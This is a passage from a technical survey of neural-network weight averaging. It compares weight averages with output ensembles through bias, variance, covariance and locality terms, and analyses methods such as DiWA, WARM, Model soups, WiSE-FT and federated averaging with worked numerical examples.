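t = 2·cos φ/(1 + cos φ)

of the way along. At an angle of 60°, t is 2/3, so the method takes two thirds of its weights from the midpoint and one third from the pretrained model.

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, tested this method on two of Jang and colleagues' public checkpoints. Mean accuracy over three shifted test sets was 41.3% and 41.9% for the fine-tuned models, 43.6% for the plain average of their weights, and 48.9% for Model Stock. Closeness to the centre is unlikely to explain Model Stock's 5.3-point improvement over the plain average, since going from two runs to fifty added only 1.1 points in the table above, on a somewhat different group of test sets. Most of the improvement probably comes from including the pretrained model's weights, since that model alone scored 47.2%.

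### When more diversity makes things worse

Abe and colleagues tested whether an ensemble improves if training pushes its members to disagree. They trained 574 output ensembles from scratch, adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2% with a strong one. The pattern was the same on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10. Penalising diversity did not harm most of the large-network ensembles.

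Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident on most inputs, where disagreement can only hurt. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.95. If we want them to differ by 0.4, the best we can do is 1.0 and 0.6, which lowers the mean to 0.8. In regression, the outputs could be 1.15 and 0.75, and the mean would stay at 0.95. Extra diversity therefore tends to increase bias when classifiers are confident. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding diversity can help large regression ensembles, but that in classification, most of the added disagreement fell on inputs that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

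Diversity had limited value even when it didn't make the members worse. Abe and colleagues built more than a thousand four-network ensembles from a pool of trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those that mixed architectures did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly the same predictions.

These results don't contradict DiWA, because it doesn't reward disagreement during training, but the same trade-off appears in its experiments. Output ensembles of 20 runs scored 66.1% on OfficeHome's art images. Giving each run a different initial last layer raised this to 67.5%. Choosing hyperparameters from a much wider range lowered it to 64.3%, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to worse individual members. The weight average lost accuracy in both cases, because the members' weights were too far apart.

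## Locality: when a weight average stops behaving like an ensemble

Locality concerns the distance between the members' weights, which is a separate matter from how similar their predictions are. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = relu(w1·x) + relu(w2·x),

where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. With the weights (1, −1), the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the network computes |x|. With (−1, 1), the units exchange roles and the network still computes |x|. But the average of the two settings is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

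If a learning procedure produced only these two networks, its variance and covariance would both be zero, and the locality term would account for all of the average's failure. No diversity measure based on predictions could detect the problem, because the two networks always make the same predictions.

Conversely, networks can compute very different functions and still average well. On the input 1, the weights (10, −0.1) give an output of 10 and the weights (0.1, −10) give 0.1. Their average, (5.05, −5.05), gives 5.05, which is exactly the ensemble's output, and the two match on every other input too. Although these two members are about five times as far apart as the first pair, they average well because neither weight changes sign between them.

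### The second-order remainder

Lemma 1 puts the gap between weight average and output ensemble at O(Δ²), which leaves open what the gap consists of. Wortsman and colleagues worked this out for two models in an appendix to *Model soups*. Call the members' weights θA and θB, give the second a share α, and write δ = θB − θA. Let g(t) = f(x, θA + tδ) be the output a fraction t of the way from the first member to the second. The weight average outputs g(α), and a Taylor expansion around it gives

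g(0) ≈ g(α) − α·g′(α) + ½α²·g″(α)

g(1) ≈ g(α) + (1−α)·g′(α) + ½(1−α)²·g″(α).

The ensemble outputs (1−α)·g(0) + α·g(1). In this sum the first-order terms cancel, and the second-order terms add up to ½α(1−α)·g″(α). If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, then g″(α) = δᵀHδ, so

output ensemble − weight average ≈ ½α(1−α)·δᵀHδ.

The last factor is the curvature of the output along the line between the members, and it is zero if the output is linear in the weights. The gap is largest for equal shares, where it is δᵀHδ/8. Halving the distance between the members cuts the gap to a quarter. For the earlier toy network a·b·x with members (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9), δᵀHδ is 0.08x, so the gap is 0.01x, as found before.

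Wortsman and colleagues also give an exact version, which replaces the curvature at the weight average with a weighted mean of the curvature along the whole line, with points near the weight average counting most. The approximation is good if the curvature is roughly constant. It fails for the first relu pair, whose weight average outputs |1−2α|·|x|, a V in α with straight sides and a kink at α = 0.5. At α = 0.25 the curvature is zero, so the approximation gives no gap, but the weight average outputs 0.5|x| and the ensemble outputs |x|. Large relu networks have many such kinks, which may combine into a smoother curve.

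### A remainder of either sign

Write r for the ensemble's output minus the weight average's output. Then

(y − f_WA)² = (y − f_ens)² + 2r(y − f_ens) + r².

When r is small, the middle term matters most, and it can be positive or negative, so the locality term can lower the error as well as raise it. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the ensemble predicts 0.7, for an error of 0.09. A weight average that predicts 0.65 has an error of 0.1225, and one that predicts 0.75 has an error of 0.0625. Both cases are consistent with Proposition 1, because O(Δ̄²) limits only the size of the locality term, not its sign.

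The same expansion for M members with equal shares gives a remainder of half the average of ΔmᵀHΔm, where Δm is again member m's distance and direction from the mean. If the members are independent draws and H is roughly constant, its expected value is

½·((M−1)/M)·tr(HΣ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of one member's weights and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Adding members shrinks the variance part of the error, but it makes this remainder slightly larger. The remainder also has a non-zero mean in general, so it moves the average prediction, which amounts to a change in bias. An output ensemble of identically distributed members can't change the squared-error bias, but a weight average of the same members can, for better or worse. (The published papers don't include this extension to M members.)

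We can't tell from either formula how far apart the weights may be in practice, because for a real network we know neither the constant behind O(Δ²) nor how small Δ must be. Distance alone doesn't determine whether averaging works, as the two relu pairs show. The CLIP runs in *Model Stock* averaged well although each was about 13 units from the centre, while the first relu pair fails at a distance of 1.4. Measuring the curvature doesn't help much either, because the simplest way to estimate δᵀHδ is to compare the outputs of the two members with that of their midpoint, which already measures the gap directly.

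### A version for cross-entropy

For classifiers, Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula for the gap in cross-entropy between the weight average and an ensemble that averages scores. Let L(α) be the expected loss of the weight average. Then

loss of weight average − loss of ensemble ≈ ½α(1−α)·[−L″(α) + β²·E_x Var(Δf(x))].

Here Δf(x) is the difference between the two members' scores for each class. Var is the variance of those differences across classes, weighted by the weight average's class probabilities. The factor β multiplies all the scores and was chosen to match the weight average's confidence to its accuracy as closely as possible.

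A small change in the scores changes the loss by approximately the gradient of the loss times that change. Here the change is the second-order remainder, so the loss gap depends on the curvature of the scores. By the chain rule, L″(α) is the sum of a part that comes from this curvature and a part that would remain even if the scores were linear in the weights. For cross-entropy, the second part is approximately the variance term, so subtracting the variance term from L″(α) leaves approximately the curvature part.

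The first term in the brackets favours the weight average if the loss is convex along the line, as it is when both members lie on the sides of one basin. The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the members' scores are similar or if the weight average is confident. In an example with two classes, equal shares and β = 1, Δf is 2 higher for one class than for the other. If the weight average gives each class a probability of 0.5, the variance is 1 and the term adds 0.125 to the gap. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the term adds only 0.024.

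The formula shows that convexity alone can't make a weight average better than an ensemble, although people often explain weight averaging by saying that the members lie in one convex basin. If the scores were linear in the weights, the loss would still be convex, but the two terms in the formula would cancel and the two methods would perform equally well.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, with learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ and two levels of data augmentation. In six pairs, one model was the other's starting point. They evaluated each pair at 11 values of α on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. They had not expected the formula to be accurate at the highest learning rate, which takes the weights far from their starting point. Excluding that rate, the formula's values correlated strongly with the measured gaps in both loss and error rate, and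 usually had the right sign. With β fixed at 1, the formula was far worse at predicting the gap in error rate.

The test supports the formula as an explanation of the gap, but the formula is of little use for predicting it, because computing L″(α) requires labelled test data and the loss of the weight average at several values of α. Anyone who has these can also run the ensemble and measure the gap directly.

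### Linear mode connectivity

DiWA doesn't require the weights to be close. Ramé and colleagues relax the locality condition and ask only for linear mode connectivity, which means that the error stays low along the straight line between two members. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, which applies weight averaging to models that score the output of language models, state a precise version. For every α between 0 and 1, the accuracy of the interpolated network must be at least

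(1−α)·accuracy(θA) + α·accuracy(θB).

Swapping closeness for connectivity is convenient, but nobody has proved that Proposition 1 survives the change, and there are reasons to doubt it. (The three arguments that follow are not from the published papers.)

If the weight average and the ensemble give nearly the same outputs, the ambiguity identity guarantees that the members are linearly connected under squared error, up to a small remainder, but linear connectivity does not guarantee similar outputs. Suppose the correct output is zero for every input, and take the two ReLU networks that compute |x|. The error falls steadily from either member to the midpoint, so the members are linearly connected. However, their weight average outputs zero while the ensemble still outputs |x|, so the weight average's error is not the sum of the bias, variance and covariance terms.

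Connectivity is also a property of pairs of models, whereas DiWA averages up to 60. Low error along the lines between each pair of three models doesn't rule out high error at the average of all three.

The condition in *WARM* comes close to assuming what we want to explain. At α = ½, it requires the weight average of two models to be at least as accurate as the two models are on average. This is useful to check, but it doesn't explain why the condition holds. The condition also depends on the data, so two models may satisfy it on the validation set but not on the test set, and only the validation set is available when someone chooses which models to average.

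DiWA therefore relies on experiments to support the weaker condition. On OfficeHome's art images, Ramé and colleagues compared weight averages of two to nine models with output ensembles of the same models. The weight averages were slightly but consistently more accurate. In *WARM*, too, the accuracy curves for the two methods nearly coincided on shifted data, even for a pair of models whose learning rates differed by a factor of 2.5.

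### What shared pretraining contributes

Starting from the same random weights is usually not enough for connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Frankle and co-authors, who trained two networks from the same random weights and varied only the order of the training data. On difficult datasets such as ImageNet, interpolating between the two networks gave accuracy no better than chance. But if the runs shared the first part of their training before separating, averaging caused no loss of accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that a shared random start was sufficient on the much easier MNIST digits.

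The relu network suggests a reason. Two runs that start from the trained weights (1, −1) might end at (1.1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1.2). No weight crosses zero, so each unit keeps its role and the average equals the ensemble. Runs that start near zero could settle at (1, −1) or at (−1, 1), depending on small random differences early in training. Pretraining fixes which unit takes which role before the runs separate, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to reverse this.

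A new last layer can undo some of this benefit, since pretraining doesn't supply its weights. DiWA and WARM therefore use linear probing, which gives every run the same trained last layer to start from. On DomainBed, DiWA's average of 20 runs scored 0.3 points below the ensemble when the last layer started from random weights, and 0.4 points above it when the last layer came from linear probing.

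But shared pretraining doesn't guarantee that weight averaging will work. The BERT runs that ended up in separate low-loss regions also shared their pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models 32 times on each of four text tasks, with learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The plain average of the 32 runs' weights never beat the best single run. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement on which guessing scores zero, the best BERT-base run scored 59.1 and the average scored 0.0. They didn't report ensembles of the same runs, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from poor locality and how much from bad individual runs.

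Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, write that it "remains unclear" why averaged weights behave so much like an ensemble. They show that a plain average is the result of gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss, with each member's weights as one data point. They expect the average to do badly when the members come from separate regions of the loss surface, which a single quadratic describes poorly.

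Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, object that connectivity controls the loss only on the path itself. The loss can rise sharply a small distance from the path, and they argue that such a path is fragile under distribution shift. They trained curved paths between independently trained networks so that the loss would also stay low near the path. Under severe blurring of CIFAR-10 images, the midpoint of such a path was up to 6.09 percentage points more accurate than the midpoint of an ordinary low-loss path.

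Their objection should also apply to straight paths, but their experiments don't test that. The midpoint of one of their curves is not the average of the two networks. Each of the two networks contributes only an eighth of it, and the other three quarters come from two more sets of weights found by training.

They also point out a practical problem with batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using statistics they collect during training. Interpolating these statistics doesn't give the right values for the interpolated network, so Calatrava and colleagues recompute them from training data. DiWA avoids most of the problem by freezing these layers during fine-tuning.

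### Breaking the condition on purpose

Ramé and colleagues made the same two changes to their weight averages as to their OfficeHome ensembles, giving each run a different initial last layer or widening the hyperparameter ranges. With the wider ranges, the highest possible learning rate was about six times as high as before, and the highest weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) a hundred times as high. The accuracies on the art images, in percent, were:

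| Last layer at the start | Hyperparameters | Weight average, 20 runs | Ensemble, 20 runs | Weight average, 60 runs | Ensemble, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | mild | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 66.1 ± 0.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| different | mild | 65.0 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.3 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| shared | extreme | 56.6 ± 0.9 | 64.3 ± 0.4 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

Different last layers helped the ensemble but hurt the weight average. The weight average still beat the best single run from the standard set-up (62.9%), so violating locality can reduce accuracy without making averaging useless. Extreme hyperparameters made the weight average much worse than that single run. They also lowered the ensemble's accuracy, so violating locality explains only part of the drop.

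Tripling the number of runs hardly changed the gap between the two methods in the first two rows, as we would expect if the second-order remainder doesn't shrink as M grows. In the third row the gap narrowed from 7.7 to 5.2 points, which the estimate above doesn't explain.

It may seem strange that the last layer matters so much, since the output is linear in its weights. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows where the trouble comes from. Let gA and gB be the two encoders' features for an input, and let W_A and W_B be the two last layers. Suppose that averaging the encoders simply averages their features. Then

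output ensemble − weight average = α(1−α)·(gB − gA)ᵀ(W_B − W_A).

If the runs share a starting point, both differences are small and their product is smaller still. With separate random last layers, W_B − W_A is large from the start, so the product grows as soon as the encoders move apart. Training also moves each encoder's features in the direction that raises the correct class's score under its own last layer. The product therefore tends to be positive for the correct class, and the weight average scores that class lower than the ensemble does.

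Ramé and colleagues also looked at learning rates separately, using pairs of runs from the extreme range. The more the two learning rates differed, the more the predictions differed, and when the rates were too far apart, the weight average no longer matched the ensemble. They call this investigation preliminary. It leaves open whether the difference between the rates or their size is responsible, because two rates from this range can be far apart only if one of them is high. In *Model soups*, the higher of the two rates was already a good indicator of how the methods would compare. They had similar accuracy at low rates, but the ensemble was better at high rates.

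Averaging along a single run can also violate locality if it starts too early. *PSLA* (2021), a paper on sound recognition, compared weight averaging with prediction averaging for different starting epochs. Prediction averaging worked best when it included every checkpoint from the first epoch onwards, while weight averaging worked best when it started around the fifteenth. Early checkpoints are less accurate and further from the later ones, but including them still improved the ensemble.

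### Why the weight average sometimes wins

A weight average sometimes outperforms an ensemble, mainly on shifted data, which we wouldn't expect if it only approximated one. Wortsman and colleagues combined three CLIP models that differed in data augmentation. The weight average scored 80.24% on ImageNet against the ensemble's 80.19%, and 47.97% against 46.33% on the five shifted sets. For a much larger model, with greedy selection for both methods, the scores were 90.94% against 90.93% on ImageNet and 85.02% against 84.33% under shift. The comparison with three fixed members is cleaner, because the two greedy procedures may have chosen different members.

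Small advantages of this kind had appeared before. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) reports that averaging the weights of two checkpoints from one run raised accuracy by 1.2 ± 0.2 points, while averaging their predictions raised it by 0.9 ± 0.2 points, though the margins overlap.

DiWA leaves a full explanation to future work and refers to the cross-entropy formula, which allows the weight average to win if the loss is strongly convex along the line and the predictions are confident. *WARM* offers a different account, based on an experiment with noisy labels. Ramé and colleagues trained reward models, which learn from pairs of texts to predict which one a reader would prefer. They swapped the preferred and rejected text in 25% of the training pairs, and compared the weight average of two models with their ensemble on four kinds of data:

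- On the swapped training pairs, the weight average agreed with the false labels much less often than the ensemble did.
- On the correctly labelled training pairs, it was slightly less accurate.
- On new pairs from the training distribution, it was as good or slightly better.
- On summaries written by other models, it was better.

The weight average had therefore memorised less. The paper describes its advantage on the shifted summaries as large, although in the plotted example all the accuracies on those summaries are within about one percentage point of each other.

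The explanation uses a simplified network in which each run learns feature j with probability pj and otherwise misses it. The last layer gives the feature a fixed weight if the encoder extracts it and zero weight if not. In an ensemble of many runs, a fraction pj of the runs have the feature, so its contribution to the average output is proportional to pj. Averaging the weights instead scales the feature by pj in the encoder and by pj again in the last layer, so its contribution is proportional to pj².

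For a feature that 90% of runs learn, the factor is 0.90 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the weight average. For one that 10% of runs learn, the factors are 0.10 and 0.01. The common feature thus counts 9 times as much as the rare one in the ensemble and 81 times as much in the weight average. If each run memorises the swapped labels in its own way, the features it uses to do so are rare across runs, and averaging the weights nearly removes them. In a network with L layers, Ramé and colleagues expect the factor to be pj to the power L.

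The assumptions are strong: the features are unrelated to each other, each run learns a feature completely or not at all, and the number of runs is unlimited. The members are also far from local, since one may have learned a feature that another lacks entirely. The gap for each feature is proportional to pj − pj² = pj(1 − pj), which comes from the same product of encoder and last-layer differences that hurt the runs with different last layers. For those runs, the weight average probably loses something useful, while here it loses mostly noise.

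A feature that every run learns can still have a different relation to the label in different domains, so *WARM* goes too far in comparing this effect to methods that search for features whose relation to the label is stable across domains. On Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out, nearly every run learns to follow colour, so p and p² for colour are both close to 1. The weight average therefore keeps the misleading colour cue and suppresses any use of shape that only a few runs learned.

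## Averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned descendant

Networks fine-tuned on the same data can all learn to rely on the same misleading cue, and the model obtained by averaging their weights then relies on it too. The zero-shot model wasn't trained on that data, so it may make mistakes on different inputs. Averaging it with a fine-tuned model could therefore lower the bias, which averaging more fine-tuned models can't do except through the locality term. Proposition 1 doesn't cover such a pair, so we can't use it to determine when this happens.

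### Members from different distributions

Proposition 1 requires identically distributed members, which all have the same average prediction f̄(x). In WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned model's prediction f1(x) varies from run to run around an average f̄1(x). The zero-shot prediction f0(x) is fixed once pretraining is over, so it has no variance, and it usually differs from f̄1(x).

One could treat the zero-shot model as a fine-tuning run with zero steps and shuffle the two models, as Ramé and colleagues shuffle the checkpoints of a single run. A fair coin toss would decide which model is member 1 and which is member 2. Each member would then be equally likely to be either model, so Proposition 1 would apply.

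Unfortunately, it no longer tells us anything. (The argument that follows is an addition to the published analysis.) Suppose that the two outputs on an input x are fixed and differ by d = f1 − f0. The average prediction over coin tosses is their midpoint m. Each member lies d/2 away from m, and the two always lie on opposite sides, so the variance is d²/4 and the covariance is −d²/4. The formula for two members gives

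(y − m)² + ½·(d²/4) + ½·(−d²/4) = (y − m)².

But m is the output ensemble's prediction, so the formula reduces to the ensemble's error being equal to itself. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the models predict 0.4 and 0.8, the squared bias is 0.16, the variance is 0.04, and the covariance is −0.04. The variance and covariance terms cancel, leaving 0.16, which is the ensemble's squared error.

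For M fixed sets of weights in random order, the covariance is −var/(M−1), so the variance and covariance terms cancel for every M. Shuffling is therefore legitimate, but it leaves no variance for averaging to reduce within any one run. The only remaining variance comes from differences between runs. If the fine-tuned model's prediction has variance v(x) over fine-tuning runs, the shuffled formula for the pair gives the squared bias of the midpoint plus v(x)/4. The second term reflects how much the fine-tuned model varies, but the relationship between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' errors is included in the bias and can't be seen separately.

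Shuffling also requires equal shares. With a mixing weight of 0.8, exchanging the two models produces a different network.

### The error of the pair

It is simpler to drop the assumption of identical distributions and start again from the two models' errors. The derivation below is an addition to the papers discussed here, although the algebra is elementary and others may have published it before. Let e0 = y − f0(x) and e1 = y − f1(x). The ensemble with shares 1−α and α has the error (1−α)e0 + αe1. Squaring this and averaging over test inputs and fine-tuning runs gives

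error of the ensemble = (1−α)²·E0 + α²·E1 + 2α(1−α)·C,

where

- E0 is the zero-shot model's mean squared error
- E1 is the fine-tuned model's expected squared error, which equals its squared bias plus its variance V
- C is the average of the product e0·e1, the error cross-product.

By Lemma 1, the weight average has the same error up to the locality term.

The variance V doesn't affect C. For a given input, e0 is the same in every fine-tuning run, so averaging e0·e1 over runs replaces e1 with its mean, y − f̄1(x). C is therefore the average product of two biases. It is large if both models tend to be wrong on the same inputs in the same direction, and it is at most √(E0·bias²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

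The best mixing weight follows from setting the derivative with respect to α to zero:

α* = (E0 − C)/(E0 + E1 − 2C).

At this value the error is (E0·E1 − C²)/(E0 + E1 − 2C). The denominator, D, is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions.

The ensemble beats both models for some α between 0 and 1 exactly when C is smaller than both E0 and E1. The slope of the error curve at α = 0 is 2(C − E0), so adding a little of the fine-tuned model lowers the error if C < E0. At α = 1 the slope is 2(E1 − C), so adding a little of the zero-shot model lowers the error if C < E1. When both conditions hold, the curve is a parabola that opens upwards, falling at the left end and rising at the right, so its lowest point lies in between.

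There is also a more intuitive way to read α*. Since e0 − e1 = f1 − f0, we can write

α* = E[e0·(f1 − f0)]/E[(f1 − f0)²].

α* is the slope from regressing the zero-shot model's error on the change that fine-tuning made to its predictions, with no intercept. If the change was on average twice as large as the test labels justify, α* is 0.5. Random differences between runs enlarge the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower α*. If fine-tuning changed the predictions too little, α* is greater than 1, which means extrapolating beyond the fine-tuned model.

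Averaging can help even when both models' errors have the same sign. Suppose that, on two equally common inputs, the zero-shot model is off by 0.7 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model is off by 0.1 and 0.7, all in the same direction. Then E0 and E1 are both 0.25, C is 0.07, and the equal average is off by 0.4 on both inputs, for an error of 0.16. Squared error penalises large mistakes heavily, so it is enough that the models make their large mistakes on different inputs.

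A weaker kind of improvement is guaranteed. Rearranging the formula gives

error of the ensemble = (1−α)·E0 + α·E1 − α(1−α)·D,

which is the ambiguity identity for two members. The ensemble is never worse than the weighted mean of the two models' errors. Wortsman and colleagues, who report a matching inequality for accuracy, point out that anyone can reach this weighted mean by using the fine-tuned model with probability α and the zero-shot model otherwise. Doing better than that coin toss shows only that the predictions differ, whereas doing better than both models requires the condition on C.

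### Four cases

The table uses invented numbers to show where gains can come from. In every row, the zero-shot model has an error of 0.30 and the fine-tuned model has a squared bias of 0.20. The last column shows the alternative of averaging two independent fine-tuning runs, whose ensemble error is bias² + V/2.

| C | V | Fine-tuned error | Best α | Error at best α | Error at α = 0.5 | Two fine-tuned runs |
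|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.200 |
| 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.254 | 0.255 | 0.240 |

With C = 0.16 and V = 0, there is no variance to reduce, so the whole improvement from 0.200 to 0.191 comes from biases that partly cancel. Averaging any number of fine-tuned models would leave the error at 0.200. The improvement is small, and weighting the two models equally gives none.

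With C = 0.22 and V = 0, the two models' biases are so similar that giving the zero-shot model any positive weight increases the error. The unrestricted formula gives α* = 1.33, with an error of 0.193, so extrapolating past the fine-tuned model would reduce the error slightly if the locality term stayed small at that α.

Once variance is included, averaging can reduce the total error even when it raises the bias. With C = 0.22 and V = 0.08, the best average has a squared bias of 0.228, higher than the fine-tuned model's 0.200, but its variance is 0.026 instead of 0.080 because the formula multiplies V by α². The total error therefore falls from 0.280 to 0.254. The zero-shot model acts here as a fixed point towards which we pull a noisy prediction, which statisticians call shrinkage. This helps even though the zero-shot model's biases don't usefully cancel the fine-tuned model's. Averaging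 with a second fine-tuning run would work better, with a total error of 0.240, since it reduces variance without raising bias.

Both effects occur when C = 0.16 and V = 0.08. At α = 0.7, the squared bias falls to 0.192 and the variance to 0.039. At the best α of 0.54, the squared bias returns to about 0.201, but the variance falls further, to 0.023. When the two models' errors are less similar, the average can therefore include more of the zero-shot model, which lowers the variance without raising the bias. In this case, averaging the fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model works better than averaging it with a second fine-tuning run, even though the zero-shot model is worse on its own.

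In general, averaging in the zero-shot model can improve on the fine-tuned model only if C < bias² + V. If C is below bias², cancelling biases would be enough for an improvement. If C is between bias² and bias² + V, the improvement depends on variance and would disappear if we could remove the variance some other way.

The condition is harder to satisfy when one model is much better than the other. C equals √(E0·E1) times ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors (computed here without subtracting their means). If the fine-tuned model is better, the condition C < E1 becomes ρ < √(E1/E0). When the zero-shot error is 0.30 and the fine-tuned error is 0.28, the correlation must be below about 0.97. If fine-tuning lowers the error to 0.03 instead, the correlation must be below about 0.32.

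### Correlation shift is no longer hopeless

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging can't reduce bias, and they list the failure under correlation shift as a limitation of all weight averaging. Their argument depends on the averaged models being identically distributed, so it doesn't apply to a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant.

In an example with invented numbers, the correct output is 1 for every input in the training domain. The test domain has the same inputs, but the correct output has changed to 0 for 10% of them. The fine-tuned model predicts 0.9 on everything, because nothing in its training data distinguished the changed inputs from the rest. The zero-shot model is less certain but partly separates the two groups, predicting 0.7 on the unchanged inputs and 0.3 on the changed ones.

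| Test inputs | Share | Correct output | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged answer | 90% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| changed answer | 10% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| mean squared error | | | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

C is 0.054, well below both errors, and the equal average has the lowest error. Averaging a thousand fine-tuned models that all predict 0.9 would instead leave the error at 0.090.

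The improvement depends on what the zero-shot model learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data contained the same misleading cue, both models would rely on it, and C would be high. Weight averaging failed on Colored MNIST, but those experiments averaged networks trained on the same task and included no zero-shot model, so they don't show whether adding one would help.

### Locality along the line between the models

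The second-order remainder from the previous section, ½α(1−α)·δᵀHδ, applies to this pair with δ = θ1 − θ0. It is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and it scales with the square of the distance fine-tuning moved the weights.

It is tempting to conclude that locality is harmless as long as fine-tuning is gentle. But D also shrinks with the squared distance, because a small change in the weights causes a proportional change in the output. Putting the remainder into the squared error gives, to second order,

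error of the weight average ≈ (1−α)·E0 + α·E1 − α(1−α)·(D − E[e·δᵀHδ]),

where e is the ensemble's error. Both terms in the last bracket are of the order of the squared distance, so moving the models closer together shrinks the correction and the benefit at the same rate.

The toy network f = a·b·x shows this. Take x = 1, start from the weights (1, 1), and add a small h to both. The outputs are 1 and (1+h)², so D is about 4h², and δᵀHδ is 2h². If the correct output is 2, the error e is close to 1 and the correction removes about half the benefit, however small h is. If the correct output is 1.1, the correction removes only about 5% of the benefit. If the correct output is 0, e is close to −1 and the correction increases the benefit by about half.

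What makes locality harmless, then, is a small error or an output that is nearly linear in the weights. Lemma 3 has the same weakness, since its gain, var − cov, also shrinks with the squared distance between members, and the lemma holds only up to a remainder of that order. (This comparison of orders is not in the published papers.)

### Treating pretraining as random

The two-model formula treats the zero-shot weights as fixed, which is natural for someone who has downloaded CLIP and wants to decide how to use it. One could instead treat CLIP as one of many networks that similar pretraining could have produced. The zero-shot prediction then has its own variance, and it also has a covariance with the fine-tuned prediction because fine-tuning starts from θ0 and preserves some of its peculiarities.

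As with a shared training set, this changes the size of each term but not the total. Return to the case with C = 0.16 and V = 0.08, at equal shares, and treat its E0, E1 and C as averages over possible pretraining runs. Suppose that chance differences in pretraining account for 0.10 of the zero-shot error, 0.05 of the fine-tuned model's squared bias, and 0.06 of C. Moving these amounts out of the bias gives:

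| Pretraining is | Squared bias | Variance | Covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | 0.205 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.225 |
| random | 0.1375 | 0.0575 | 0.030 | 0.225 |

The peculiarities unique to each model move to variance, and those the two models share move to covariance. Whether an improvement comes from "cancelling biases" or "averaging out variance" is therefore partly a matter of definition. The condition that C must be below both E0 and E1 doesn't depend on that definition, because it contains only total errors. Proposition 1 still wouldn't apply with random pretraining, since the two models would still have different average predictions.

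*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear regression with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Pretraining estimates the weights from noisy data on one task by picking the smallest setting that fits exactly. Fine-tuning then picks the setting closest to the pretrained weights among those that fit a second task exactly. The paper also analyses fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, which stands in for early stopping.

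On the second task, they find that the pretrained model's error comes mainly from bias, while the fully fine-tuned model's error comes mainly from variance because it fits the noise in its labels. Averaging the weights balances bias and variance. The locality term is zero because the model is linear.

Calculating C for a simple version of their model shows where the gain comes from. (This calculation is not theirs.) Assume that test inputs vary equally in all directions, and let u be the difference between the correct weights for the second task and the pretrained weights. The squared length of u is E0. Fine-tuning can change the weights only in directions that its training inputs span. In those directions it removes u's component but adds error from label noise, and it leaves the rest of u unchanged. The fine-tuned model's bias is therefore exactly the part of u that it still shares with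 the pretrained model, so C equals bias².

In this borderline case between the two sources of gain, biases alone can't make the average better than the fine-tuned model, but any amount of label noise can. If the squared length of u is 0.30 and fine-tuning removes 0.20 of it, C and bias² are both 0.10. With a noise variance of 0.05, the fine-tuned error is 0.15, and the best α is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.14. Without noise, the best α is 1.

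Hao and colleagues also argue that averaging achieves this balance better than a penalty does, but the two methods are equivalent when the training inputs are equally long and perpendicular to each other. In that case, the penalty shrinks every part of the fine-tuning step by the same fraction, which gives exactly a weight average of the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. Any advantage of averaging must therefore come from data in which some directions are stronger than others, as in real datasets.

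The linear model probably understates how much biases can cancel, because it doesn't capture how fine-tuning can damage what the pretrained network did well in directions unrelated to the new data. Hao and colleagues also allow test inputs to vary more in some directions than in others, in which case C can be above or below bias².

### A parallel in federated learning

Federated learning has long averaged the weights of models that are not identically distributed. In this method, many devices or organisations, called clients, train one network together without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current network, the clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. Client k's share of the average is nk/n, the fraction of all the training data that it holds. A client with only photographs of cats and trucks will produce a very different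 model from one with only photographs of birds and ships.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Model Averaging in Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, extend the decomposition to this setting. Write ck for client k's share and bk(x, y) for its bias, the gap between the correct output and the average prediction of models trained on its data. Their Theorem 1 is then

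E[error of the average] = E_(x,y)[(Σ ck·bk)² + Σ ck²·vark + Σ ck·ck′·cov_kk′] + O(Δ²),

where the last sum runs over pairs of different clients. They divide each bias into a "training bias" on the client's own data and a "heterogeneous bias" on everyone else's. Together with variance, covariance and locality, this makes five factors. For any given input and client, only one of the two biases can be non-zero, so the division is a matter of labelling.

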